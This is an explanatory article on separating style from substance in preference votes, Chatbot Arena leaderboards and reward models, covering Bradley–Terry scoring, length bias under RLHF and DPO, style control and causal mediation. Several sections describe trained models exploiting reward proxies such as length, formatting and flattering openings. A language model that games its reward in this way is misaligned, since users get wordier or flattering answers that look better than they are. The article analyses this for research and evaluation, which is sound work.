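# Separating style from substance in preference judgments and reward models

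## How preference scores are made and how style enters them

Many requests to large language models, such as those for a cover letter or travel advice, have no single correct answer. Developers therefore rely on comparisons, in which a person or another model looks at two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers combine these choices to rank models and also use them as training data. Each choice depends on how an answer looks and sounds as well as on what it says, but the record of it doesn't separate the two.

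### One question, two answers

Suppose someone asks how many days February had in 1900 and gets two answers. The correct one is a single line saying 28, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The wrong one has a heading, "29 days" in bold, a bulleted list saying that every fourth year is a leap year, a calendar emoji, and an offer to help with other dates.

Style is how an answer is presented, including its length, markdown (the simple markup that produces headings, bold type and bullet points), emojis, wording, sentiment and tone. Substance is what the answer says, and whether it is correct, complete and relevant. A reader who knows the rule about century years will pick the plain answer, but one who doesn't has little to go on except style and may well pick the other. In most real pairs, style and substance are harder to separate. A longer answer is often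 longer because it contains more, so its length is both a matter of style and a rough sign of completeness.

### From a vote to a leaderboard score

The best-known public source of such votes is Chatbot Arena, a website launched by the research group LMSYS in May 2023 and later renamed LMArena. By the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), it had collected over 3 million votes. A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can keep chatting before choosing a winner, declaring a tie or rejecting both answers as bad. Only after the vote does the site reveal the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for comparisons instead of marks because a large crowd of strangers would never share one grading standard. Hiding the names also stops visitors from judging a model by its reputation,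 as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, but visitors can still see how each answer is formatted.

Suppose a visitor asks two models about February 1900 and votes for model B, whose answer is wrong. The vote becomes one row of data that lists model A, model B and the winner, B. The basic ranking uses only these three values, not the prompt, the answers or the visitor's reasons. The worked example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of the open-source code behind its leaderboards, loads only those three columns.

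The Bradley–Terry model turns these rows into one strength score per model. If s(A) and s(B) are the strengths of two models, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

The difference between two models' strengths is the logarithm of the odds that the first beats the second. Logistic regression finds the strengths that make the recorded wins and losses most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. Only differences between strengths affect these probabilities, so whoever runs the fit has to pick a zero point.

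The site first used the Elo system from chess, which updates a player's rating after every game and so gives recent games more weight. This suits chess players, who can improve, but most language models on the site are fixed versions, so the order of votes should not matter. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December post on the ranking method, announced the switch to Bradley–Terry for this reason. The site kept the chess scale. A model's rating on that scale is its strength multiplied by 400/ln 10, about 174, plus a constant such as 1000.

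On this scale, a gap of 100 points means the higher-rated model wins about 64% of the time. *GenAI Arena* (2024), which describes a similar voting platform, gives the example of 1200 against 1100. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one (*ArtifactArena*, 2026), or a win rate of about 91%.

The gaps are much smaller than that at the top of a leaderboard. In the *Arena-Rank* example, the first model has 1124 points and the tenth has 1061, so the first should beat the tenth in only about 59% of their contests. An advantage that turned an even contest into 55 to 45 would be worth 35 points, enough to move the tenth model up to third.

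Style can supply such an advantage because a model's habits recur in every contest, so they don't average out over thousands of votes the way careless clicks do. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. With four smaller open models, accuracy was 96.3%, and it fell only to 93.0% when the models were told to write one short paragraph and to 91.4% when they were told to use plain text. The classifier still exceeded 90% after another model had rephrased the texts, so some of the differences it detects are probably in content rather than style.

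If q is the part of a model's strength that comes from substance and b is the part that comes from its usual style, the log-odds that model A beats model B are (q(A) + b(A)) − (q(B) + b(B)) in every contest. The regression therefore estimates the sum q + b for each model. More votes make this estimate more precise but don't separate q from b, which is why LMArena's style-controlled leaderboards add measured features of the answers to the regression.

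Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, so substance clearly still counts for a good deal. The Bradley–Terry model also has a limit unrelated to style. It ranks all models on a single scale, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*.

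### From a label to a trained model

Developers also collect preferences privately, from paid annotators or from other sources, in order to train models. Each label consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. From many such labels they train a reward model, typically a language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number for a given prompt and answer. Fang and colleagues show that the equation is the same as on the leaderboard and only the objects change: strengths now belong to answers and no longer to models. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

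−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, the same S-shaped curve as in the formula above. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the rejected one's.

A leaderboard score covers only the models that people voted on. A reward model takes text as input, so it can score answers that nobody has labelled. This makes it useful, but it also lets style affect the score. Any feature of the text that helps predict the label will reduce the loss, whether that feature is correctness or bullet points. If annotators pick bulleted answers like the wrong one about February slightly more often than chance, a reward model that adds a little for bullet points will fit the labels better than one that does not.

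Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model. Developers start with a model that has learned to follow instructions from good examples, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. This model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm in early work was usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A penalty with weight β keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data.

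Best-of-n selection is cruder and leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. It makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to a frozen reference copy. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) call the change in an answer's log-probability, multiplied by β, an "implicit reward". Bias in the labels can affect this reward just as it can affect a separate reward model.

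An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts, in place of a human, to say which of two answers is better or to grade one. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the example of using GPT-4 to judge answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, as a cheap approximation of human preference. LLM judges have biases too. Park and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the win rates GPT-4 gave a group of mid-sized models correlated at 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens (words or pieces of words) in their answers. A correlation across models cannot prove that length caused the higher win rates, because better models may also put more content in their answers.

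### How a small preference becomes a large one

One of the datasets Park and colleagues used was a collection of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. Its preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and its rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. After ordinary DPO training on this data, their model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

Part of the explanation is that always selecting the highest-scoring answer amplifies small biases. Annotators who slightly prefer longer answers still choose the shorter one nearly half the time. But if best-of-n selection compares eight equally good answers and the reward model adds a tiny bonus for length, it selects the longest every time.

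In RLHF and DPO the penalty softens this, and one can calculate by how much. In theory, the fully trained model produces an answer with a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(reward/β)

If annotators prefer the longer of two answers of equal substance 55% of the time, the reward gap under Bradley–Terry is ln(55/45), or 0.20. Dividing that gap by β gives the exponent, which is 2.0 at β = 0.1. If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, the trained model then favours the longer one by 7.4 to 1, or 88% of the time. The odds are 55 to 1 at β = 0.05 and only 1.5 to 1 at β = 0.5. Park and colleagues trained with these same three values and got longer answers from the smaller ones. Real training stops short of the theoretical optimum, so the calculation gives only the direction and rough scale of the effect. A large β reduces this effect, but it also holds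 back every other change that the reward would bring, including the improvements.

A learned bonus for length also doesn't automatically stop at the longest answer an annotator saw. The DPO model's answers were far longer than typical answers in the data, at lengths where annotators had expressed almost no preferences.

The reward model can exaggerate the bias before optimisation starts. The classic evidence comes from *A Long Way to Go*, in which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and then ran PPO with each. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to open questions, Stack contains preferences inferred from upvotes on technical question sites, and RLCD contains dialogues with machine-made labels. The language models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the effect sizes are dated, but the mechanism does not depend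 on them.

| Singhal and colleagues | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens per answer, before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
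| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The top two rows show a striking contrast: "longer is better" predicts the labels poorly, barely beating a coin toss on WebGPT, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely among answers to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the course of training. The reward models' predictions stayed near 50/50 on most pairs. Their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to follow length, which is easier to learn than correctness.

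To see how much of PPO's gain came from length, the same team grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. Almost none of the gain remained on WebGPT. About half remained on Stack, possibly because its answers were already near the length limit.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. The resulting models won about as often against the starting model as those trained on the learned reward. This reflects poorly on the reward models, though the win rates come from language models simulating human annotators, which the researchers warn may also favour length.

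The extra words were not necessarily padding. On WebGPT, the length-only training produced answers averaging 118 tokens, which won 56% of comparisons with the starting model. Taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48%. If the simulated annotators had rewarded length alone, the longer answers should have won more often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model ruled out repetitive filler and pushed the model towards more descriptive answers. They also grant that optimising for length may be legitimate when it brings more information.

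Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same tendency for longer answers to score higher when they scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on Anthropic's data. They illustrate the damage with a request to use the saying "a stitch in time saves nine" in a sentence. Before PPO, the model wrote one sentence about a brother who never puts off repairs, and afterwards it wrote two sentences about looking after a car. Shen and colleagues count this as a decline because the request was for a sentence, but some readers might prefer the longer version.

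## Deciding which parts of presentation should be removed

To judge whether the longer answer about the stitch in time was worse than the short one, someone first has to decide whether the extra words count in its favour, against it, or not at all, and no measurement can settle that. Every method for separating style from substance depends on this kind of decision, because the method removes whichever features its user lists. When the team behind Chatbot Arena introduced style control, it listed an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang concede in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that choosing what to control for is partly a matter of interpretation.

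Li and colleagues imagine two models. Model A writes good code and gets facts right but is terse, while model B makes more mistakes but writes long, well-formatted answers. They say that which model is better has more than one dimension, so they estimate the effects of style and substance separately. That works for a leaderboard, which can show two rankings. But a reward model has to output one number, so whoever trains it must decide how much to reward B's formatting.

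Removing the effect of tables from a leaderboard score changes only how existing models rank. But if a reward model ignores tables, training won't reward the next language model for writing one, even when a reader needs it.

### The case for keeping presentation

Suppose someone wants to compare four phone contracts on price, data allowance and length. A paragraph and a table that give these twelve facts have the same substance, but the table is more useful for choosing a contract because it lists the prices in one column. In the paragraph, the reader has to find each price and remember it while looking for the next.

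Sometimes the format is part of the request. If a user asks for a table and gets a paragraph, the answer has a fault of substance. The same is true when a computer program reads the answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, notes that some developers feed a model's output straight into an application that needs a precise format. A stray heading can break such an application. Users also have standards they wouldn't think to mention, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the corresponding document for the Claude models, asks the model to meet them.

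An analyst who subtracts the effect of headings from votes may also be overruling sound choices. Voters know why they asked, how much time they have and how much they already understand, and the analyst does not.

Reader studies give this case some support. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) paired professional fact-checkers' articles about false COVID-19 claims with articles that language models wrote on the same claims. They asked 99 American adults to compare five pairs each, without mentioning AI. Readers preferred the model's article for clear language in about 62% of the 495 comparisons, and at the same rate for including the necessary information and for persuasiveness. The human articles averaged 351 words and the models' 334, and the articles in each pair were similar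 in length, so length can't explain much of the result.

Readers explained that the models' articles started with the main point, left out side issues and kept a calm tone. They also found the language easy to follow, although the models' articles scored as harder to read on standard readability formulas, which use word and sentence length. The articles may therefore have seemed clear largely because of their organisation. However, the articles in each pair had different authors and content, so the study can't isolate the effect of organisation.

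Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, kept the content of the compared texts closer. They had GPT-3.5 improve paragraphs from research papers on language processing, using prompts that colleagues and students reported using on their own writing. Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 pairs of original and improved paragraphs, with two people rating each pair. On average, they rated the improved versions 0.38 standard deviations clearer and 0.26 more exciting. The difference in trustworthiness, 0.10, was not statistically significant. The content still changed somewhat, because the model often removed references.

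The evidence from *LLM or Human?* is weaker still. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 readers with machine-learning expertise three kinds of research abstract: the original, a version edited by a small language model, and one that the model wrote from the full paper. On a clarity scale from −2 to 2, readers who knew which was which rated the edited abstracts about 1.38 and the originals 0.98. Readers who didn't know rated them 0.82 and 0.63. The differences in clarity were not statistically significant.

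All three studies used models that are now well out of date. More importantly, they measured readers' opinions of a text and didn't test whether readers understood more, remembered more or made better decisions. The phone-contract argument depends on those effects.

### The case for removing it

A vote may record a preference that the voter formed with very little attention. Zhou and colleagues accepted participants who spent more than five minutes on their five pairs, which totaled about 3,400 words. Someone just over that limit would have read almost 700 words a minute, more than twice a normal reading speed. A reader at that pace notices headings and lists but will probably miss a wrong date.

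Readers in the study also described the models' articles as professional, partly because they cited reputable organisations. Zhou and colleagues note that citations can create this impression even when they are wrong or their sources don't exist. The researchers did not check the articles' factual quality, so nobody knows how often the preferred article was the less accurate one.

A model can also add surface features such as headings with a few tokens, whether or not its answer is correct. This matters because a feature can win votes either by helping the reader directly or merely by being more common in good answers, so that a hurried reader takes it as a clue. Suppose 60% of careful answers have headings and only 20% of careless ones do. Seeing headings then triples the odds that an answer is careful. Once developers train models on the resulting votes, nearly all answers will have headings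 and the clue will become worthless, but a reward model trained on the old votes will still add points for it.

Even a feature with direct value can be overdone. Suppose k bold phrases add 0.4k − 0.04k² to a page's value for the reader. The added value peaks at five phrases, returns to zero at ten and falls to −3 at fifteen. If annotators compared only pages with zero to four bold phrases, the page with more bold would always be better. A reward model that fit a linear function to their choices would prefer fifteen phrases to five.

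In the DPO experiment by Park and colleagues, a slight preference for longer answers in the data produced a far wordier model. Commercial models have also had stylistic excesses. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 to give "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". In March, it had reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" in another model. These habits may come from over-rewarded style, but OpenAI doesn't state their cause.

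Defenders of presentation can reasonably reply that people read most answers in a hurry, so an answer that works only for a careful reader will fail many of them. A feature can also be valuable even if it is easy to add. Paragraph breaks take almost no effort, and few people would want to do without them. Excessive formatting is a reason to limit the credit it earns, but a reward model that gave no credit for headings would value a twenty-page report without any as highly as one that readers can navigate. A reward model can instead vary the weight with the request, as some later methods do for length.

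The best argument for adjusting for presentation is that people who want a readable answer don't necessarily want readability to make up for mistakes. Whoever asked how many days February 1900 had wanted the correct number, 28, and a clear layout would hardly make up for an answer of 29. Formatting is also easier to change than correctness. ChatGPT's settings let users choose a base style and adjust warmth and emoji use, and Anthropic has Claude suggest specifying the desired length or format as a prompting technique. An adjusted ranking is therefore more useful to a company that will impose its own format, while someone who uses a chatbot with its default settings has reason to look at the raw ranking.

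Both sides can accept a table that helps readers and object to a layout that hides an error, but they disagree about features whose value nobody has measured. The decision to remove such a feature should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A leaderboard can publish one ranking that controls for the feature and one that doesn't, and let readers choose. With a reward model, training passes the mistake on to every answer the language model writes.

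### What developers ask of their models

Published guidelines mostly call for presentation that fits the context. OpenAI ranks the instructions in its document by authority and puts as many as possible at the lowest level, called "guideline", where context alone can override them. For instance, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI justifies having defaults with the example of a request for code, where a model without further guidance would have to work out each time whether to explain the code or just deliver it. The company revised the document on 18 August 2026, and its announcement mentions no new rule on formatting or length.

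Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgment in its models and keeps strict rules to a minimum. It wants Claude to serve people's long-term interests and warns against flattery and technology that people use out of compulsion. It has been more specific about formatting in its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. In one for an earlier Claude model, Anthropic wrote that Claude "avoids over-formatting responses" with elements such as bold emphasis and headers.

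A reward model that adds a fixed bonus for every bullet point is hard to reconcile with either approach, because the bonus is the same whatever the user asked for. Models also don't always follow the guidelines. On tests that covered tone along with many other behaviours, OpenAI measured overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Correcting a habit can also have side effects. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it. The company had intended it to improve the length of answers, but monitoring tools detected an increase in flagged content. OpenAI did not explain the connection.

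### Testing one feature at a time

"Style" covers features as different as tables and compliments, so it makes sense to decide separately whether to remove each one. The arguments above suggest three tests.

A presentation feature passes the task test if it helps readers do what they came to do. A researcher can test this by writing two versions of an answer that differ only in that feature, giving each to a different group of readers, and comparing how quickly and accurately the groups answer questions about the content. Asking readers which version they like is not enough, because they may like a feature that doesn't help them.

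A feature passes the reflection test if readers would approve of its influence on them once they knew about it. The test borrows a standard from Anthropic, which considers people's reliance on its models acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may be happy not to learn how to write it. Applying the test to votes would mean showing voters the same answer without the feature, pointing out any errors in it, and asking whether they stand by their choice.

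People's judgments can also be biased when they reflect. Miletić and Falk interviewed five participants after their study and found generally negative views of AI writing, although the study's ratings had favoured it. Akpinar and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated identical texts far more highly when they were labelled "Human" rather than "AI". Researchers using a reflection test should therefore ask about the feature without revealing who wrote the answer.

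The optimisation test checks whether the feature still helps once models produce as much of it as the reward encourages. A developer can have the reward model pick the best of, say, 64 answers to each prompt, or briefly train a language model against it, and then repeat the task test on the results. A feature that was only a clue to quality will fail, while one with direct value will pass up to a certain amount, which is a sensible cap.

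The table applies these tests to five features. The entries are judgments, since none of the reader studies isolated any of these features.

| Feature | Helps the task? | Endorsed on reflection? | Survives optimisation? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | Yes, if it marks what the reader is looking for | As a way to find things, yes; as a sign of correctness, no | Only in small amounts | Keep, with a cap |
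| Table | Yes, for comparing several items on several points | Usually | Only if the reward depends on the request | Reward where the request calls for a comparison |
| Emoji | Seldom in factual answers, sometimes in casual messages | Varies between readers | Unlikely | Remove unless the user wants them |
| Longer derivation | Yes, if the reader needs to learn or check the method | Yes for the steps, no for padding | Steps can; word count cannot | Credit the steps and remove the bonus for length |
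| Flattering opening | No | Rarely | No | Remove |

Whether to remove the effect of bold text depends on what the score is for. Bold text helps people find a claim but has no bearing on whether the claim is true. In the wrong answer about February, it made "29 days" easy to find, and it would have done the same for "28 days". Someone ranking models by accuracy should remove its effect, while someone training a chat assistant has reason to keep a little of it.

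Whether a table is useful depends on the content. A table suits a comparison of four contracts on three points but not the answer to a yes-or-no question, and rewarding tables in general will produce them in both cases. A single formatting coefficient for all prompts applies the same adjustment to both, although the effect of formatting on votes varies by task.

Emoji use depends on the person more than other parts of presentation do. Emojis may suit someone writing a birthday message but irritate a lawyer asking about a lease. A reward averaged over many annotators would lead a model to use as many emojis for one as for the other, so emoji use is better left to a user setting, as it now is in ChatGPT.

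Worked derivations are the hardest case because the steps that make an answer longer can also make it better. Li and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for reasoning questions and say that their method doesn't account for it. Suppose someone asks for 17% of 240. One answer is "40.8". Another shows that 10% is 24, 7% is 16.8, and the two add up to 40.8. A student needs the second answer, but a person filling in a form needs only the first. A third answer might restate the question and remark on how useful percentages are, which helps neither person. Token counts can't distinguish useful steps from padding, so controlling for length alone removes credit for both. A more careful grader would delete each sentence in turn and check whether the reader has lost anything needed to follow or verify the result.

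The flattering opening is an easier case. "What a brilliant question!" adds nothing to an answer about leap years, and few people would want it to affect whether they judge the answer correct. If every reply begins that way, it no longer works as a compliment. But a grader should treat praise as substance when it is specific and could be false. For example, if someone shares a poem and the reply singles out the third line as the strongest, that is feedback. Tone can also mislead without flattering anyone, most importantly when an answer sounds more certain than it should.

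## Choosing the causal question: style as confounder or mediator

Anyone who removes length from a ranking has to decide what the new ranking should measure. It could measure how often each model wins when the two answers happen to be equally long, or how often each model would win if an editor cut or padded every answer to the same length. The regression behind style-controlled leaderboards estimates the first win rate, which equals the second only under assumptions that preference data often violate.

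### Confounders, mediators and two kinds of effect

A confounder is a variable that influences both the cause under study and the outcome, producing a misleading association between them. Votes on Compar:IA, a chatbot comparison site run by the French government, may be confounded when visitors choose which models to compare. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 of these votes, and visitors had chosen both models in 19% of them. Suppose programmers tend to choose model A, and A performs better on code than on other tasks. A then gets more than its share of coding questions and wins more often than it otherwise would. The visitor's occupation is a confounder here because it influences both which model appears and which one wins. Compar:IA picked the models at random for 72% of the votes, which removes the link between visitor and model.

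A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect. If model A usually writes long answers and voters like them, length is a mediator between the model and the vote.

The total effect of a model is the whole difference that it makes to the vote when it replaces another model, including whatever comes through length. The controlled direct effect is the difference that remains when someone holds the mediator at a fixed value. In symbols,

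CDE(l) = E[vote | do(model = A, length = l)] − E[vote | do(model = B, length = l)]

where E is an average and "do" means that someone sets the value instead of waiting for cases in which it occurs. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a medical example: is it safer for people aged 50 to 59 to catch the disease in China or in Italy? The country is the cause, death is the outcome, and age is the mediator, because the country influences how old the patients are. The answer for 50-year-olds need not hold for 80-year-olds, so there is a separate controlled direct effect for every age group.

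### A diagram of one vote

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the diagram for a single contest, the model has an arrow to the answer's style, because models have lasting habits of presentation, and another to "worked out the solution", because some models solve more problems than others. Style and "worked out the solution" each have an arrow to the vote. "Worked out the solution" also has an arrow to style, because a model that has solved a problem has steps to write down, and these make the answer longer. The visitor's question has arrows to "worked out the solution", style and the vote, because a hard question makes a solution less likely, a request for a comparison makes a table more likely, and visitors judge some subjects better than others.

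The site picks the two models before either writes an answer, so an answer's style, including its length, can't influence which model wrote it. Length is therefore a mediator, not a confounder, of the model's effect on votes.

The literature uses both terms. Li and colleagues call length a confounder in their account of style control for Chatbot Arena. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) adjusts a benchmark on which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The paper treats length as an "undesirable mediator" and the adjusted score as an estimate of a direct effect, though it also uses "confounder" in places. "Confounder" seems to be becoming the more common term. *MedArena* (2026), which describes a leaderboard based on clinicians' preferences, includes a "confounder analysis" of style, and *Towards Faithful and Controllable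 Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the AlpacaEval adjustment as removing a "confounding factor".

The Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval methods use nearly the same calculation. Both predict the log-odds of a win from the models' strengths plus a term for the difference in length, and then leave that term out of the score. But calling length a confounder or a mediator affects what people conclude. Someone who thinks of length as a confounder will regard the raw ranking as contaminated and the adjusted ranking as corrected. If length is a mediator, the raw ranking is a good estimate of the total effect, and the adjusted ranking is an attempt to answer a different question.

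Calling a mediator undesirable requires a separate judgment that no causal diagram can justify. *MedArena* counts the presence of citations as a style feature, alongside length, headings, lists and bold text. Citations may impress a clinician without informing her, but they may also let her check a dose, and the diagram has the same arrows in both cases.

If the question is instead whether bold text wins votes, bold text becomes the cause and the model becomes a confounder, because it influences both how much bold text an answer contains and how good the answer is. This confounding is large in the Compar:IA votes. Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning when they ignored which model had written each answer, but only 11.0% higher odds when they added a term for each model.

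With a reward model, the cause of interest is the answer's content. Shen and colleagues draw length as a confounder in their diagram of reward modelling, and suggest that it may share a cause with the answer's other features. Thoroughness could be such a cause, since a thorough writer checks more facts and writes more. Controlling for length would then remove a misleading association between correctness and the vote. But where an answer is long because it includes the working, its length is a result of solving the problem, and controlling for length removes some of the credit for the solution.

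### When extra length is only a habit

Suppose model A's strength exceeds model B's by 0.2 on the log-odds scale after style control. A's answers are always one standard deviation longer than B's, and that much extra length adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning. A's total win rate is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.7)) = 67%

and its win rate at equal length is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)) = 55%

On the Elo scale, A leads by 122 points in the raw ranking and by 35 in the adjusted one. If the regression estimates the effect of length correctly, both numbers are correct. Voters who see the unedited answers will choose A 67% of the time. If A's developer trained it to write as briefly as B without losing any content, A would win 55% of the time.

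The example assumes that extra length helps A and B equally. If A fills the space with useful steps and B fills it with padding, A's advantage will be larger when both answers are long than when both are short. The direct effect then varies with length, and *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that subtracting it from the total effect no longer gives a meaningful figure for the part that comes through length. The comparison would therefore have to specify a length. There may be no natural choice, because *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many requests have no well-defined expected length.

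### When extra length comes from being right

In this example, model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B 50%, independently of each other. Correct answers are always long, because they contain the working, and wrong ones are always short. Voters pick the correct answer if only one is correct and otherwise choose at random.

| Contest | Share of contests | Lengths | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
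| Both correct | 40% | Both long | 50% |
| Only A correct | 40% | A longer | 100% |
| Only B correct | 10% | B longer | 0% |
| Both wrong | 10% | Both short | 50% |

A wins 20% + 40% + 0% + 5% = 65% of all votes, but only 50% in the contests where the lengths match. A regression with a term for length will therefore rate the two models equally, even though A is correct far more often and these voters care only about correctness.

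The same thing happens if voters choose the correct answer only 90% of the time. A then wins 62% of all votes. The regression fits the data perfectly with a length coefficient of ln 9, or 2.2, and a difference of exactly zero between the models, so a good fit does not rule out this mistake.

Suppose an editor padded every wrong answer until it was as long as a correct one. These voters would still pick the correct answers, and A would still win 65%. Length has no influence on their votes, so the model's true controlled direct effect is as large as its total effect. The regression's estimate of 50% is therefore wrong even for the question of how often A would win if the answers were equally long.

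Voters who can't tell right from wrong could produce the same table if they picked the longer answer and tossed a coin when the lengths matched. A would still win 65%, but padding every wrong answer to full length would now bring A down to 50%, and the regression would be right. However many votes we collect on these two models' answers, we can't tell which kind of voter cast them. To find out, we have to change the length of an answer without changing whether it is correct, and see whether the votes change.

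Even if the analyst knew which answers were correct, adding correctness to the regression wouldn't restore A's advantage, which comes entirely from being correct more often. A and B tie when their answers are both correct or both wrong. Correctness influences both length and the vote, as a confounder would, but it is also part of the model's effect that the analyst wants to keep. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological studies, lists variables like this as a separate type of confounding.

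To work around this, the analyst can first estimate how much length affects preferences among equally correct answers, then fix the length coefficient at that value and re-estimate the models' strengths without a term for correctness. Even this fails in the example, where the effect of length can't be estimated because no model wrote a long wrong answer. The method also requires someone to mark the answers for correctness, and a developer who has those marks can compare the models on them directly.

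Real data lie somewhere between the two examples. On Compar:IA, models that format more heavily also tend to have higher raw ratings (correlation 0.60). Strong models may structure their answers clearly because that is part of answering well, or the formatting itself may have raised their ratings. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that they can't determine from the votes how much each explanation contributes.

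### What a causal reading assumes

The example with the correct answers fails because an unmeasured factor affects both an answer's style and the vote. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem for reasoning questions. They describe their analysis as observational and hoped to follow it with randomised trials of length and markdown. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment. They listed prompt difficulty, answer correctness, refusals and the earlier conversation among the unmeasured influences.

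Voters can also cause this problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like detailed answers more than other people do. An analyst who doesn't know who is voting could mistake the experts' taste for everyone's. Randomly assigning models protects the estimate of the total effect, since voters can't influence which models they get, but it doesn't prevent this mistake, because the length of an answer isn't randomized.

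Regressions on observed choices sometimes give the right causal answer. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports a regression fitted to language models' choices between numbers and between names. The researchers then built pairs that differed in one feature and were as alike as possible in the others. On these pairs, the regression's predicted win rates correlated with the actual ones at 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names. However, whether a number is a multiple of ten is easy to compute, while a regression on chatbot votes can account for whether the model worked out the solution only if someone checks.

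A causal reading also requires overlap (also called positivity), meaning that every model must have produced answers across the range of styles being compared. If one model always writes more than the other, the data contain no comparisons at equal length, so the regression estimate relies on extrapolation.

Suppose A's answers are always between 1,500 and 2,500 characters longer than B's, and A's log-odds of winning rise steadily from 0.6 to 0.8 over that range. Extending the straight line back to equal length gives log-odds of 0.3, or a 57% win rate. But the votes would fit equally well with a curve in which the first few hundred extra characters raise the log-odds far more than later ones do. The true value at equal length could then be −0.4, or a 40% win rate, which would make A the weaker model.

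D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, raised this objection against length-controlled AlpacaEval, which doesn't check for overlap. They fine-tuned the same small Llama model in many ways. One version, trained to imitate a stronger model's answers, wrote on average 1,883 characters more than the original, and its length-controlled win rate rose by 6.99 points. Their preferred version wrote 520 characters more and gained 5.08 points. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, the verbose version gained at most 2.45 points and the preferred one 7.65. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that the verbose version wrote too few short answers for the length adjustment to work.

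This is suggestive at most, because they didn't examine the overlap directly and the two benchmarks measure different things. On a later set of MixEval-Hard questions, the verbose version gained 5.05 points and the preferred one 5.95, so the mismatch nearly disappears. The objection doesn't depend on this example, though, and it applies especially to AlpacaEval, which estimates a separate length coefficient for each model. Chatbot Arena's regression estimates one length coefficient for all models, so it can use data from models whose answers vary in length, but only by assuming that extra length has the same effect for every model.

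Partial overlap also causes problems. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that few answers are both complete and concise, so there is little evidence about how much people value each quality. They tested the general problem with truthfulness and instruction following, two rated features in a public dataset that had a correlation of 0.63 across the full dataset. They generated preference labels from a known formula, trained reward models on sets in which the two features were more or less correlated, and tested the models on pairs in which one answer was better on one feature and worse on the other. Accuracy on these pairs was 64.5% after training on uncorrelated features and 57.8% after training at a correlation of 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the loss.

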